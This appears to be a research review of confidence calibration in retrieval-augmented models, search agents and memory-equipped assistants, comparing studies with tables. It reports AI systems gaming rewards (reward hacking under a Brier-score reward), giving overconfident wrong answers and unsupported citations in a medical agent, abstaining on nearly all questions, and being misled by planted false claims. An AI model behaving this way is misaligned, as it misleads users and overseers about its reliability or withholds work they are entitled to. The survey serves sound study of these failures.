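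In one example, training lowered Llama's confidence but did not correct its answer. The question asked for the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*. One passage gave the correct answer, Rigel VII, and two others gave false ones, Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama answered "Omicron Persei 8" with 80% confidence. After training, it identified the conflict, disregarded all three passages, and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. That answer was also wrong and appeared in none of the passages, but the low confidence would give a user reason to check it.

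The rule about contradictions works better for fabricated passages than for outdated ones. If a search returns both of Harlow's addresses, the model has no knowledge of its own to help it choose, but the dates of the two emails would show which address is current. For a famous company, the model's own knowledge may be older than either document. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's knowledge can be stale, and leave conflicts between older and newer information to later work.

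### Why these results look worse than Zhou's

With ordinary search results, all four of Liu's models had average calibration errors above 0.4, while the English agreement score in Zhou's experiment, a Brier score, never rose above 0.192. These measures use different scales. A Brier score averages squared gaps, so it can't be smaller than the square of the expected calibration error. An error of 0.4 requires a Brier score of at least 0.16, so a model could score 0.4 on Liu's measure and 0.192 on Zhou's.

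How confidence is measured explains some of the rest. With the same model and the same English questions, without passages, Zhou's scores were 0.127 by agreement and 0.445 by stated confidence. Liu and colleagues also measured confidence by how often an answer recurs across samples. Compared with stated confidence, this cut the calibration error of their two DeepSeek models from 0.407 to 0.190 and from 0.437 to 0.170. It helped only modestly for Llama and was slightly worse for Qwen, so stated confidence cannot be the whole explanation.

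The tasks also differed. Unlike Liu's prompts, Zhou's never included passages written to support a false answer. Zhou's models could refuse to answer, and the scores excluded refusals, while Liu's prompts required an answer even when a model would otherwise have declined. Most of Liu's test sets also required the model to combine several facts, while one document was enough to answer each of Zhou's questions. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so how much each one matters is unknown.

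The two experiments mostly agree on the condition they share. Both found fairly small errors when the correct passage was present and the others were merely unhelpful. The poor results come from prompts where the answer was missing or other passages contradicted it.

### Whether retrieval itself makes models overconfident

Search improved calibration in Liu's experiments. The four models had average errors between 0.54 and 0.68 when they answered without any passages, and between 0.42 and 0.52 when they answered the same questions with passages from a keyword search.

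Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found the opposite. They had trained a Llama model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 10. When they added the top search result to its prompt, both accuracy and calibration error rose, as in the invented figures for the purchasing agent. The results may differ because the models were not equally well calibrated to begin with. Liu's models were so overconfident without passages that any gain in accuracy narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, while a model that has already learned to state sensible numbers has more room for its calibration to get worse.

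Jang and colleagues also questioned choosing documents by similarity. On their validation questions, accuracy was 11% higher with the top nine documents available than with only the top one, so the most similar document was often not the most useful. Their system, CalibRAG, replaces the similarity score with a forecast of how likely a user relying on the document is to decide correctly. To train the forecaster, they had a language model play the user and decide ten times from each document, then recorded the share of correct decisions. CalibRAG ranks 20 documents by this forecast, which it also shows to the user as its confidence. If even the best document scores below 50%, it can rewrite the query and search once more.

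On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require two documents, CalibRAG reached 42.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.106. Asking GPT-3.5 to rank the documents gave 38.5% and 0.248. The calibration comparison somewhat favors CalibRAG, because the researchers treated GPT-3.5's ranking scores as confidence, although the scores weren't designed for that. CalibRAG's forecast is still a better proxy than similarity, since it estimates something close to the actual goal. It does not solve the problem of stale facts, because the forecaster receives the question and the document but no separate information about whether the document is current.

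### Passages on the right subject without the answer

Much of what a search returns is relevant but unhelpful. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train to Marseille makes it sufficient.

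The definition does not require the plausible answer to be true. The researchers chose this deliberately so that software could apply the test without an answer key, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. But the old Harlow note clearly states the address as 14 Dock Road, so it counts as sufficient and would pass a filter for sufficiency. The filter would catch the problem only if the system retrieved both addresses and nothing showed which was current, because contradictory information counts as insufficient.

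The models in the study, now at least two generations out of date, declined to answer less often when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from declining 84.1% of questions to 52%, GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer. But when the passages didn't contain it, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained, although Claude abstained more than the others.

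These results seem to contradict Zhou's, where irrelevant passages made models refuse more, but the two are hard to compare. Zhou's Qwen model refused only 2.7% of questions without passages, so its refusal rate could hardly fall, and Gemini's could not rise because it refused everything. The passages also differed, since Joren's included both sufficient and insufficient ones. Neither result supports a general rule that retrieval makes models refuse more or less often.

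Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining whenever the context is insufficient, because the models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. The models had often learned the answer in training, or the passage supplied a missing step in reasoning they could otherwise complete. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. A strict filter would discard all of these correct answers, including the correct guesses, and so bring back over-refusal.

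Instead, the researchers used the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those most likely to be. Among the answers the models still gave, the share that were right rose by 2–10%. The firm can set the threshold for withholding answers, making it stricter for shipping labels than for a first draft. On the hardest set of questions, the label did not help one of the models, Gemma 27B, which was right less than a fifth of the time.

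### An outdated passage beside the current one

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested outdated passages directly in *HoH*. They compared monthly Wikipedia snapshots from June to November 2024 and turned facts that had changed into questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They evaluated models on 10,000 of these questions, and a language model graded the replies as right, uncertain or wrong. The prompt included today's date, the date each passage last changed, and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

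Each row of the table compares two prompts that contain three passages each. Both include the current passage and a distracting one, which is on a similar subject but lacks the answer. The third passage is another distracting one in one prompt and the outdated version of the current passage in the other.

| | Right, third passage distracting | Right, third passage outdated | Wrong, third passage distracting | Wrong, third passage outdated |
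|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

Adding one outdated passage more than tripled the rate of wrong answers for every model, even though the current passage was also present and both carried dates. Distracting passages did little harm by comparison. Llama-70B still answered 92.6% of questions correctly with six of them beside the current passage.

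Reordering the passages did not solve the problem across models. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama-70B answered correctly 90% of the time when the newer one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with 42% correct when the newer passage came first and 70% when it came last. An order tuned on one model could therefore make another much less accurate.

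Filtering by date at the search stage also made the search engine miss current documents more often. Without weighting for age, its top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Weighting by age lowered these shares to 50% and 70%.

The researchers also tested whether the models could tell which passage was current. Llama-70B answered 93% of the questions correctly when it judged both passages correctly. When it recognised the outdated passage as outdated but not the current one as current, it answered only 52% correctly and 36% wrongly. Labelling old information as outdated may therefore not be enough if nothing tells the model what to use instead. The same problem arises when an agent's stored notes disagree with a current record.

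Ouyang and colleagues call the models dangerously overconfident when only outdated passages are available, but they did not measure confidence. They observed that the models gave wrong answers instead of expressing uncertainty. Their outdated passages were earlier versions of the same article, often nearly identical to the current one. Old material on the open web varies more, which could make it easier or harder to spot.

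### How often current models guess

The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or earlier, and most are small. The results show that the errors can occur and how they arise, but not how often today's systems make them.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has tested newer models for guessing, but its AA-Omniscience test has them answer factual questions from memory, without retrieval. Among the questions a model does not get right, the firm counts how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

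A high rate does not mean that most answers are wrong. A model that knew 90% of the answers and guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 6% of all questions. A model that knew only half of the answers and guessed on 11% of the rest would also be wrong on about 6%, but it would leave far more questions unanswered.

A low rate also does not show that a model will abstain once a search has filled its prompt with text. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it was given no passages, but on fewer than one in five when it was given some. Testing this on current models would mean asking the same questions with no passages, with ten irrelevant passages and with one outdated passage, and counting the guesses in each case. An agent that searches in several steps would need a further test, because it also decides when to stop searching.

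## Search agents trained only to get the answer right

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. Developers often teach this by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Search-R1, a widely copied training method, the score depends almost entirely on whether the final answer matches an answer key, with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

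This reward is a proxy for what users want. The firm in the Harlow case wants the right address, but it also wants to know when the agent is unsure and which email the address came from. Training on final answers doesn't reward the agent for providing either.

### More confidence in wrong answers

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first answered from memory, the second could search Wikipedia using instructions in its prompt, and the third had also been trained with Search-R1. Each version stated its confidence, which the researchers averaged over the questions that all three got wrong. They repeated the comparison on mathematics problems, replacing search with a tool that runs code and using a different training recipe.

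| | From memory | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search), accuracy | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| Confidence on shared wrong answers | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search), accuracy | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| Confidence on shared wrong answers | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code), accuracy | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| Confidence on shared wrong answers | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |

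With search, the model became more accurate but also more confident in its wrong answers. On Natural Questions, about two-thirds of the rise in confidence came with training and the rest with access to search. With code, which the model used for mathematics problems, confidence in wrong answers fell at each step. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search engine returns pages whether or not they answer the question. They did not test this explanation, and the change of subject may account for some of the difference. The trained mathematics agent was still far too confident, with 87% confidence on AIME problems it got wrong.

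Overall calibration may still have improved. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 28 percentage points while confidence on the shared errors rose by 7, so the gap between confidence and accuracy probably narrowed. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured that gap for a 7B search agent on eight sets of questions. Training on final answers raised the agent's average accuracy from 14% to 37% and lowered its calibration error from 0.633 to 0.518. But its confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 58% to 55%, where random confidence would give 50%.

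For a firm that ships without a check at 90% confidence, the shift in wrong answers is the more worrying result.

### Larger search agents

Evidence on larger agents is mixed. *BrowseConf* (2025), a test of web agents on hard research questions, reports that even the best model was right only 53% of the time when it stated 90–94% confidence. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found calibration errors between 31 and 76 percentage points for eleven models. GPT-5.5 had an error of 48 points and answered 35% of the questions correctly. However, the researchers had removed questions that a weaker agent answered correctly several times, so the remaining questions were ones that agents tend to get wrong. Some models also left out their confidence, which made the figures less reliable.

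*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) shows that search agents need not be this overconfident. With the same questions and search tools, GPT-5 had a calibration error of 9–14 points, while GPT-4.1 had an error of 55–69. A better search engine lowered the error for most models. GPT-5's error fell from 13.5 to 9.1 points as its accuracy rose from 56% to 70%.

None of these tests also ran the same model without search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) did, with four commercial models on 783 factual questions. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.17, and both also rose for the other three models. Kale attributes the increase in calibration error to overconfidence, but that can't be the whole explanation. Overconfidence alone produces the most error when a model states 100% confidence on every question, and the error then equals its share of wrong answers, which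 is 0.093 for GPT-5 with search. Each of the four models has a reported error above its limit, so some of the error must come from underconfidence or a problem in the calculation.

An overconfident agent's stated confidence can still help in choosing among its answers. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt each question 16 times and kept the answer with the highest stated confidence. Accuracy rose from about 9% for a single attempt to 24.6%.

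### Why the reward encourages guessing

Under a right-or-wrong reward, a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. Training should therefore reduce abstention, and Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) observed this in *EchoSpec*. They deleted the passages that contained the answers to a set of questions and told a 7B model that it could abstain. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of training on final answers, it abstained on 3–14%, depending on the run.

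Yang and colleagues also planted eight paraphrases of one false claim in the document collection and left the page with the correct answer in place. The false claims overturned 58–73% of the answers the agents had previously got right. A model with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion. The copies filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching before they reached the correct page. Similarly, ten shipping records that mention Dock Road could crowd out the one email with Harlow's new address.

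Training on final answers made this second problem only four or five percentage points worse, so most of the trust in repeated claims existed before that training. The training had a much larger effect on abstention.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues kept the Search-R1 training procedure but changed the reward. The agent makes several attempts at each question and ends each one with an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. The software scores the attempts and makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. The researchers had to decide how the score should combine correctness with confidence.

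One option is to subtract the Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong answer earns 0 − 0 = 0. An agent that finds a question hard can therefore give any answer, state zero confidence, and earn as much as it would for a right answer at zero confidence.

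The margin-separated reward, which Xuan and colleagues designed to prevent this, uses a different formula for each outcome:

Right answer: R = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

Wrong answer: R = −β₂q²

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence matters. With both equal to 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Brier reward, right | Brier reward, wrong | Margin reward, right | Margin reward, wrong |
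|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0. When the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal, the agent still does best by stating its true chance of being right, as under the Brier reward. If β₁ were larger than β₂, the agent could raise its expected reward by overstating its confidence.

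The difference matters most on hard questions. An honest agent with probability p of being right earns an average of p² under the Brier reward and p + p² under the margin reward with equal weights of 1. Raising p from zero to 10% therefore adds 0.01 to the average Brier reward and 0.11 to the average margin reward, so the Brier reward does very little to train a weak model to search better.

The results for two of the three models that Xuan and colleagues trained were:

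| | Final answers only | Brier reward | Margin reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions, accuracy | 43.1% | 22.3% | 45.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.528 | 0.091 | 0.303 |
| 3B, SimpleQA-verified, accuracy | 34.8% | 21.2% | 36.6% |
| Calibration error | 0.610 | 0.027 | 0.192 |
| 7B, Natural Questions, accuracy | 61.1% | 65.2% | 69.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.363 | 0.221 | 0.238 |

The margin reward reduced calibration error by 23% to 68%, with the largest reduction for the 3B model on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions not used in training. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.7 percentage points to a gain of 8.2. The Brier reward gave the lowest calibration errors but halved the 3B model's accuracy on Natural Questions. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

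Xu and colleagues did not reproduce that finding when they trained a 7B agent with each reward separately. Averaged over eight sets of questions, the Brier reward gave 36.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.188, while the margin reward gave 33.5% and 0.300. Training on final answers alone gave 37.0% accuracy, so the Brier reward lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The two teams started from different versions of the model, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even in the original experiment, the Brier reward raised the 7B model's accuracy on Natural Questions, so a model does not always learn to exploit the flaw in the reward's formula.

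Xu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts an agent's confidence after training without changing its answers. It gave the lowest average calibration error of all their methods, 0.151. But on seven of the eight sets, the results are consistent with an agent that reports roughly 50% confidence every time. A right answer had only a 54% chance of getting a higher confidence score than a wrong one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that succeeded on only 5.7% of steps. Training cut their mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, and much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that they usually failed.

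The margin reward lowered confidence overall, and it also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the 3B model on Natural Questions, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 60% to 70%. The gain is useful, but a clerk who used this confidence to choose which labels to check would still miss many errors.

This training also does not teach an agent to doubt an old page. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and their reward depended on an answer key. If a page and the key contain the same outdated fact, the agent gets the highest reward by repeating it with full confidence.

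### Rewards for abstaining

A reward can also make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. Yang and colleagues show that answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 80% when λ is 4.

Agents can learn to abstain far too often. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave an agent a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, so in theory it should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%. But when they started reinforcement learning without first showing the agent worked examples, it abstained on 99.9% of questions.

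Yang and colleagues suggest why such a small reward can have such a large effect. The standard training method divides each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question. If every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, the size of the abstention reward cancels out, and 0.05 has the same effect as 0.5. Zhang, Fan and colleagues got better results by tying the reward to how often the model could answer each question. Starting from a model that had seen worked examples, they raised the share of its answers that were right from 55.9% to 66.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

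*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for abstaining with a confidence penalty. Its model receives five fixed passages for each question, so it is not a search agent. The method calculates the model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Right answers earn between 0.5 and 1, depending on confidence, and wrong answers between −1 and −1.5. Even a wrong answer given with little confidence therefore earns less than any right answer.

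The reward for abstaining lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and depends on the other attempts at the same question. Suppose six attempts gave an answer and only one was right. Under CalibraRL's formula, the probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below one half is then about 94%, and the reward for abstaining is 0.44. If five of the six had been right, the reward would have been −0.44.

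With a Llama model on Natural Questions, the reported scores imply the following outcomes.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

For every hundred questions, CalibraRL produces 38 fewer wrong answers but also 23 fewer right ones. That trade-off is good if a clerk can look up the missing addresses and a misdirected parcel is expensive, but poor for a tool whose users can easily spot mistakes.

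With CalibraRL, average calibration error fell by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. This average is not comparable with the 68% from Xuan and colleagues, which was their best single result. CalibraRL's figure also compares the trained models with the original ones, not with models trained on final answers. It covers only the questions each model chose to answer, so some of the fall may come from declining questions rather than from better-calibrated confidence.

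### Right answers with unsupported reasons

Besides confidence, a reward for final answers leaves out whether an agent's reasons came from the documents it retrieved. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) studied this in *MedAgent-R1*, using a medical agent built on a 7B Qwen model. The agent searches clinical guidelines, medical databases and research abstracts, then writes an evidence summary with citations and answers the question.

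Chen and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples, keeping only those with correct answers and well-supported claims. They then used reinforcement learning to train two versions, one rewarded only for right answers and one also rewarded for support from the retrieved text. GPT-5.5 graded the responses on five qualities from 0 to 5, and the composite score is the average of the five grades.

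| | Worked examples only | Then rewarded for answers | Then rewarded for answers and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions answered correctly | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Composite score | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| Claims uncited or unsupported by their citations | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |

Rewarding the agent only for correct answers improved correctness, relevance and consistency, so the composite score rose even though factual support fell. A team that looked only at that score would have missed that nearly a third of the agent's claims now lacked support. Two physicians checked 300 claims and found a similar gap between the two reinforcement-learning versions. The same pattern appeared in a 14B model, where the share of unsupported claims rose from 15.2% to 30.5%.

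In one example, two versions of an agent were asked which drugs to give a man with newly diagnosed diabetes and a previous heart attack. Both correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. The version rewarded only for correct answers searched once, found a guideline, and then added from memory that a trial had shown 38% fewer major cardiovascular events. The trial had shown 14% fewer, and 38% was the reduction in deaths from cardiovascular causes. The agent also gave an uncited kidney-function limit that largely agreed with the drug's official label. Unsupported claims can be true, but a doctor can't tell from the summary which ones are.

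Chen and colleagues call this "confident hallucination", although they did not measure the agent's confidence. To prevent it, they withhold the reward for a right answer unless a separate language model judges that every claim follows from a cited passage. Ignoring small adjustments for the quality and number of searches, a right answer with an average support score of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.45. A wrong answer with equally good support gets 0.45, and a right answer with one unsupported claim gets −0.25.

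Without this condition, but still with a general reward for support, 12.8% of claims were unsupported. When the researchers doubled the weight on support, the agent began to hedge and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

### Ignoring the evidence or trusting it too much

To find out whether the agents used what they retrieved, Chen and colleagues replaced the passages with ones retrieved for other questions. Accuracy fell from 74.6% to 69.4% for the agent rewarded only for correct answers, and from 75.1% to 58.5% for the agent also rewarded for support. With no evidence, the agent rewarded only for correct answers still got 67.8% right, so it could answer most questions from memory and had little need for the documents it cited.

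The exact size of these drops is uncertain because the starting figures are the same as the averages over the full exam sets, while the test used a sample of 800 questions. The comparison with replaced passages is more reliable because both agents faced the same sample, and the agent trained for support scored 11 points lower. It should have ignored the irrelevant text, but it seems either to have been misled by it or to have lost some of its ability to answer without help.

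A reward for final answers alone can encourage an agent to follow repeated false claims, as the search agents did, or to ignore its documents, as the medical agent did. One plausible reason for the difference is how much each model already knew. Xuan's 3B model answered only 15.5% of Natural Questions from memory, so most of its reward had to come from retrieved text. The medical agent already knew enough to answer most of its multiple-choice questions correctly. Chen and colleagues also expect models to ignore documents most where they have strong prior knowledge. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving one agent both familiar and unfamiliar questions and replacing the evidence for each.

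When facts change, either habit can produce an outdated answer. An agent that answers from memory may cite a new guideline while recommending the treatment it learned from an old one. An agent that relies on retrieved text may follow an old guideline because the search returned it. Neither the reward for support nor a filter for sufficient context would catch the second error, because an outdated source can fully support an outdated answer.

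### In what sense these are Goodhart failures

The medical case fits Goodhart's law closely. Before reinforcement learning, the agent was trained on examples in which right answers came with good support. Rewarding only the answers then made them more often correct but less well supported, so the score became a worse guide to whether the agent had reasoned from evidence. This resembles causal Goodhart, because the agent can raise its score by recalling an answer, without the reasoning that the score was supposed to reflect.

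Training search agents only on final answers made some errors harder to notice, and abstention is the clearest example. When a model declines about half of the questions for which the evidence is missing, its decision to answer is some sign that it has the evidence. The training removed most of that signal. The evidence from confidence is weaker, because calibration did not get worse on every measure. Confidence on shared wrong answers rose in Xuan's experiment, but average overconfidence fell in Xu's. The agents also answered more questions correctly.

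## Personal assistants that act on expired facts about the user

Personal assistants such as ChatGPT keep notes about their users, and these notes go out of date when someone moves house, changes jobs or falls ill. Users seldom tell the assistant that a note is out of date, so it has to infer this from other things they say.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can make such inferences. In its main example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user mentions having broken a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second conversation never mentions cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should stop suggesting the bike. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict, meaning that a new statement, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, invalidates an earlier belief about the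 user, though no later statement explicitly withdraws or corrects it.

Some implicit conflicts concern a single attribute, such as where the user lives. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Other conflicts, which Chao and colleagues call propagated conflicts, spread from one attribute to another. The assistant has to infer, for instance, that a broken leg changes not only the user's health but also how the user can get to work.

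Some clues that a fact has expired are weaker than others. In another of the paper's examples, a user who had got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The assistant should conclude that the user has left Portland, but someone on a long holiday in Arizona could tell the same story.

### Three ways of asking

Language models wrote the 400 scenarios in STALE, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. Half involve a single attribute and half are propagated. Software placed the old and new conversations among unrelated ones to make a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). It also filtered out unrelated conversations that might have revealed the change.

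Each scenario has three questions, for 1,200 in all. For the cyclist, they would be roughly as follows. The first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second presupposes the old fact by asking for a scenic route for the user's daily ride. The third asks for the best way to get to a meeting at the office tomorrow, without mentioning bikes or injuries.

An assistant could reasonably pass the second question by asking whether the leg had healed, because the grading instructions accept any answer that detects the false premise or acknowledges the new situation. Without that leeway, the question might look like a trick, since someone who asks for a cycling route might have recovered.

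The first figure in each table cell is for changes to a single attribute, and the second is for propagated changes. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMEM is the researchers' own.

| | Direct question | Old fact presupposed | Plan requested | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
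| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models without a memory system, usually identified a fact as expired when asked about it directly. When the question presupposed the old fact, it mostly answered as if the fact were still true, and the other models did so nearly every time. Chao and colleagues did not record stated confidence, so these results can't be used to calculate calibration, but a user would rarely have seen any sign of doubt.

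Models also did not always use the changes they detected. Qwen3.5-27B detected 76% of single-attribute changes when asked directly but accounted for only 39% of them when it made plans.

The models without a memory system had both conversations in their prompts, so a failed search cannot explain their errors. (The researchers removed some unrelated sessions to fit GPT-4o-mini's smaller token limit.) To look for other causes, they examined attention weights in two Qwen models. These weights indicate how strongly a model draws on one stretch of text when processing another. The models drew on both the old and the new conversation when processing the question, but drew very little on the old conversation when processing the new one. They therefore showed little sign of having reconciled the two before the question arrived. When they planned correctly, they tended to draw relatively more on the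 new conversation while processing the question. The samples were small (at most 20 examples per group), and attention weights don't establish what caused an answer.

### Why finding the new fact was not enough

A memory system could in principle do this reconciling in advance. Four of the five existing systems that Chao and colleagues tested (Mem0, Zep, LiCoMemory and A-Mem) did no better than GPT-4o-mini alone. LightMem, the fifth, did best, so the researchers examined where it went wrong.

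| LightMem | Direct question | Old fact presupposed | Plan requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence among the 20 memories retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old evidence ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| New evidence ranked first | 5.2% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers when it retrieved the new evidence | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

LightMem missed most expired facts when it saved their replacements. It compared each new memory with the most similar ones in the store, and the old fact was among the top three in 60.5% of cases. But it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update, so it caught about 2% of the expired facts at this stage. The rest stayed in the store with the same status as the newer facts.

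Similarity search then favoured the old fact whenever the question mentioned it. A request for a cycling route resembles a memory about cycling much more than one about a broken leg. In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. Asked directly, the assistant correctly answered that the user had moved. But for a request for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, the search ranked the Seattle memory first and the best Austin memory tenth, and the assistant began its answer with advice about Seattle.

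Ranking does not explain all the errors. Planning requests mention neither fact, and the old evidence ranked first for only a quarter of them, yet the assistant still got 78.6% wrong when it had the new evidence. To plan the commute correctly, it would have had to infer that an injury was relevant to getting to the office.

Multiplying the figures in the table shows that LightMem had the new evidence and still gave a wrong answer to 43% of direct questions, 77% of presupposing ones and 53% of planning requests. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited errors on STALE and three other memory benchmarks and reached a different diagnosis. Systems answered wrongly despite having sufficient evidence in only 5.8–13.7% of cases, and answered wrongly after failing to retrieve it in 47.4–66.1%.

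The teams may disagree partly because they checked different things. Chao and colleagues checked whether the new statement was among 20 memories, and Xiang and colleagues checked whether the memories contained enough evidence for the correct answer. A memory about a broken leg passes the first check, but whether it passes the second depends on how much the auditor expects the assistant to infer from common sense.

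The cause also seems to depend on the memory system. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems on a small GPT-5 model and found that most errors came from failing to retrieve the right memory. LangMem was an exception on questions about facts that had changed. It had the right memory among its top three for 78% of these questions but answered only 50% correctly.

### Settling the conflict before anyone asks

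CUPMEM tries to resolve conflicts when a new fact arrives. It sorts facts about the user into ten fixed areas of life, such as health or transport, each divided into slots. When the cyclist reports the broken leg, CUPMEM files the injury under health. A language model then predicts which other areas the injury might affect, and the system collects the stored facts in those areas, including the one about cycling to work. It adds a limited number of other memories in case the prediction missed something.

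The language model next decides whether each old fact should stay active, become stale, be replaced by a new value or be marked unresolved. The bike commute would become stale. Since the user has not mentioned another way of getting to work, CUPMEM would mark the current commute as unknown, so that it cannot default to the old habit. When the user later asks a question, CUPMEM identifies the facts the question assumes, checks their status and blocks any that have expired. It keeps stale facts as history instead of deleting them.

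With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gains were on questions that presupposed the old fact, where the model alone had scored zero. Planning remained weak, at 32% for single-attribute changes and 43% for propagated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any memory system, scored 71% and 55% on the same requests.

CUPMEM's design suggests a reason. Direct and presupposing questions name the old fact, so CUPMEM can look it up and find that it is stale. A planning request doesn't name it, so the assistant must first identify which facts about the user matter. Even if it knows that the bike is ruled out, it still has to work out what to recommend instead.

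Strict grading explains only a little of the gap. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers, and its grades matched the researchers' own on 95.8% of the 240 answers they checked. It accepted only 2 of the 133 answers they considered wrong, but it rejected 16.7% of the plans they considered right. If it also rejected 16.7% of CUPMEM's correct plans, the true planning scores would be about 38% and 52%. That correction is uncertain, because the researchers checked answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, not from CUPMEM.

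Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best among the models, but it had also written the questions, and its own phrasing may have been easier for it to interpret. Writing test material did not guarantee a good score, though. GPT-5.2 wrote the new statements, and GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series, scored only 15.7%.

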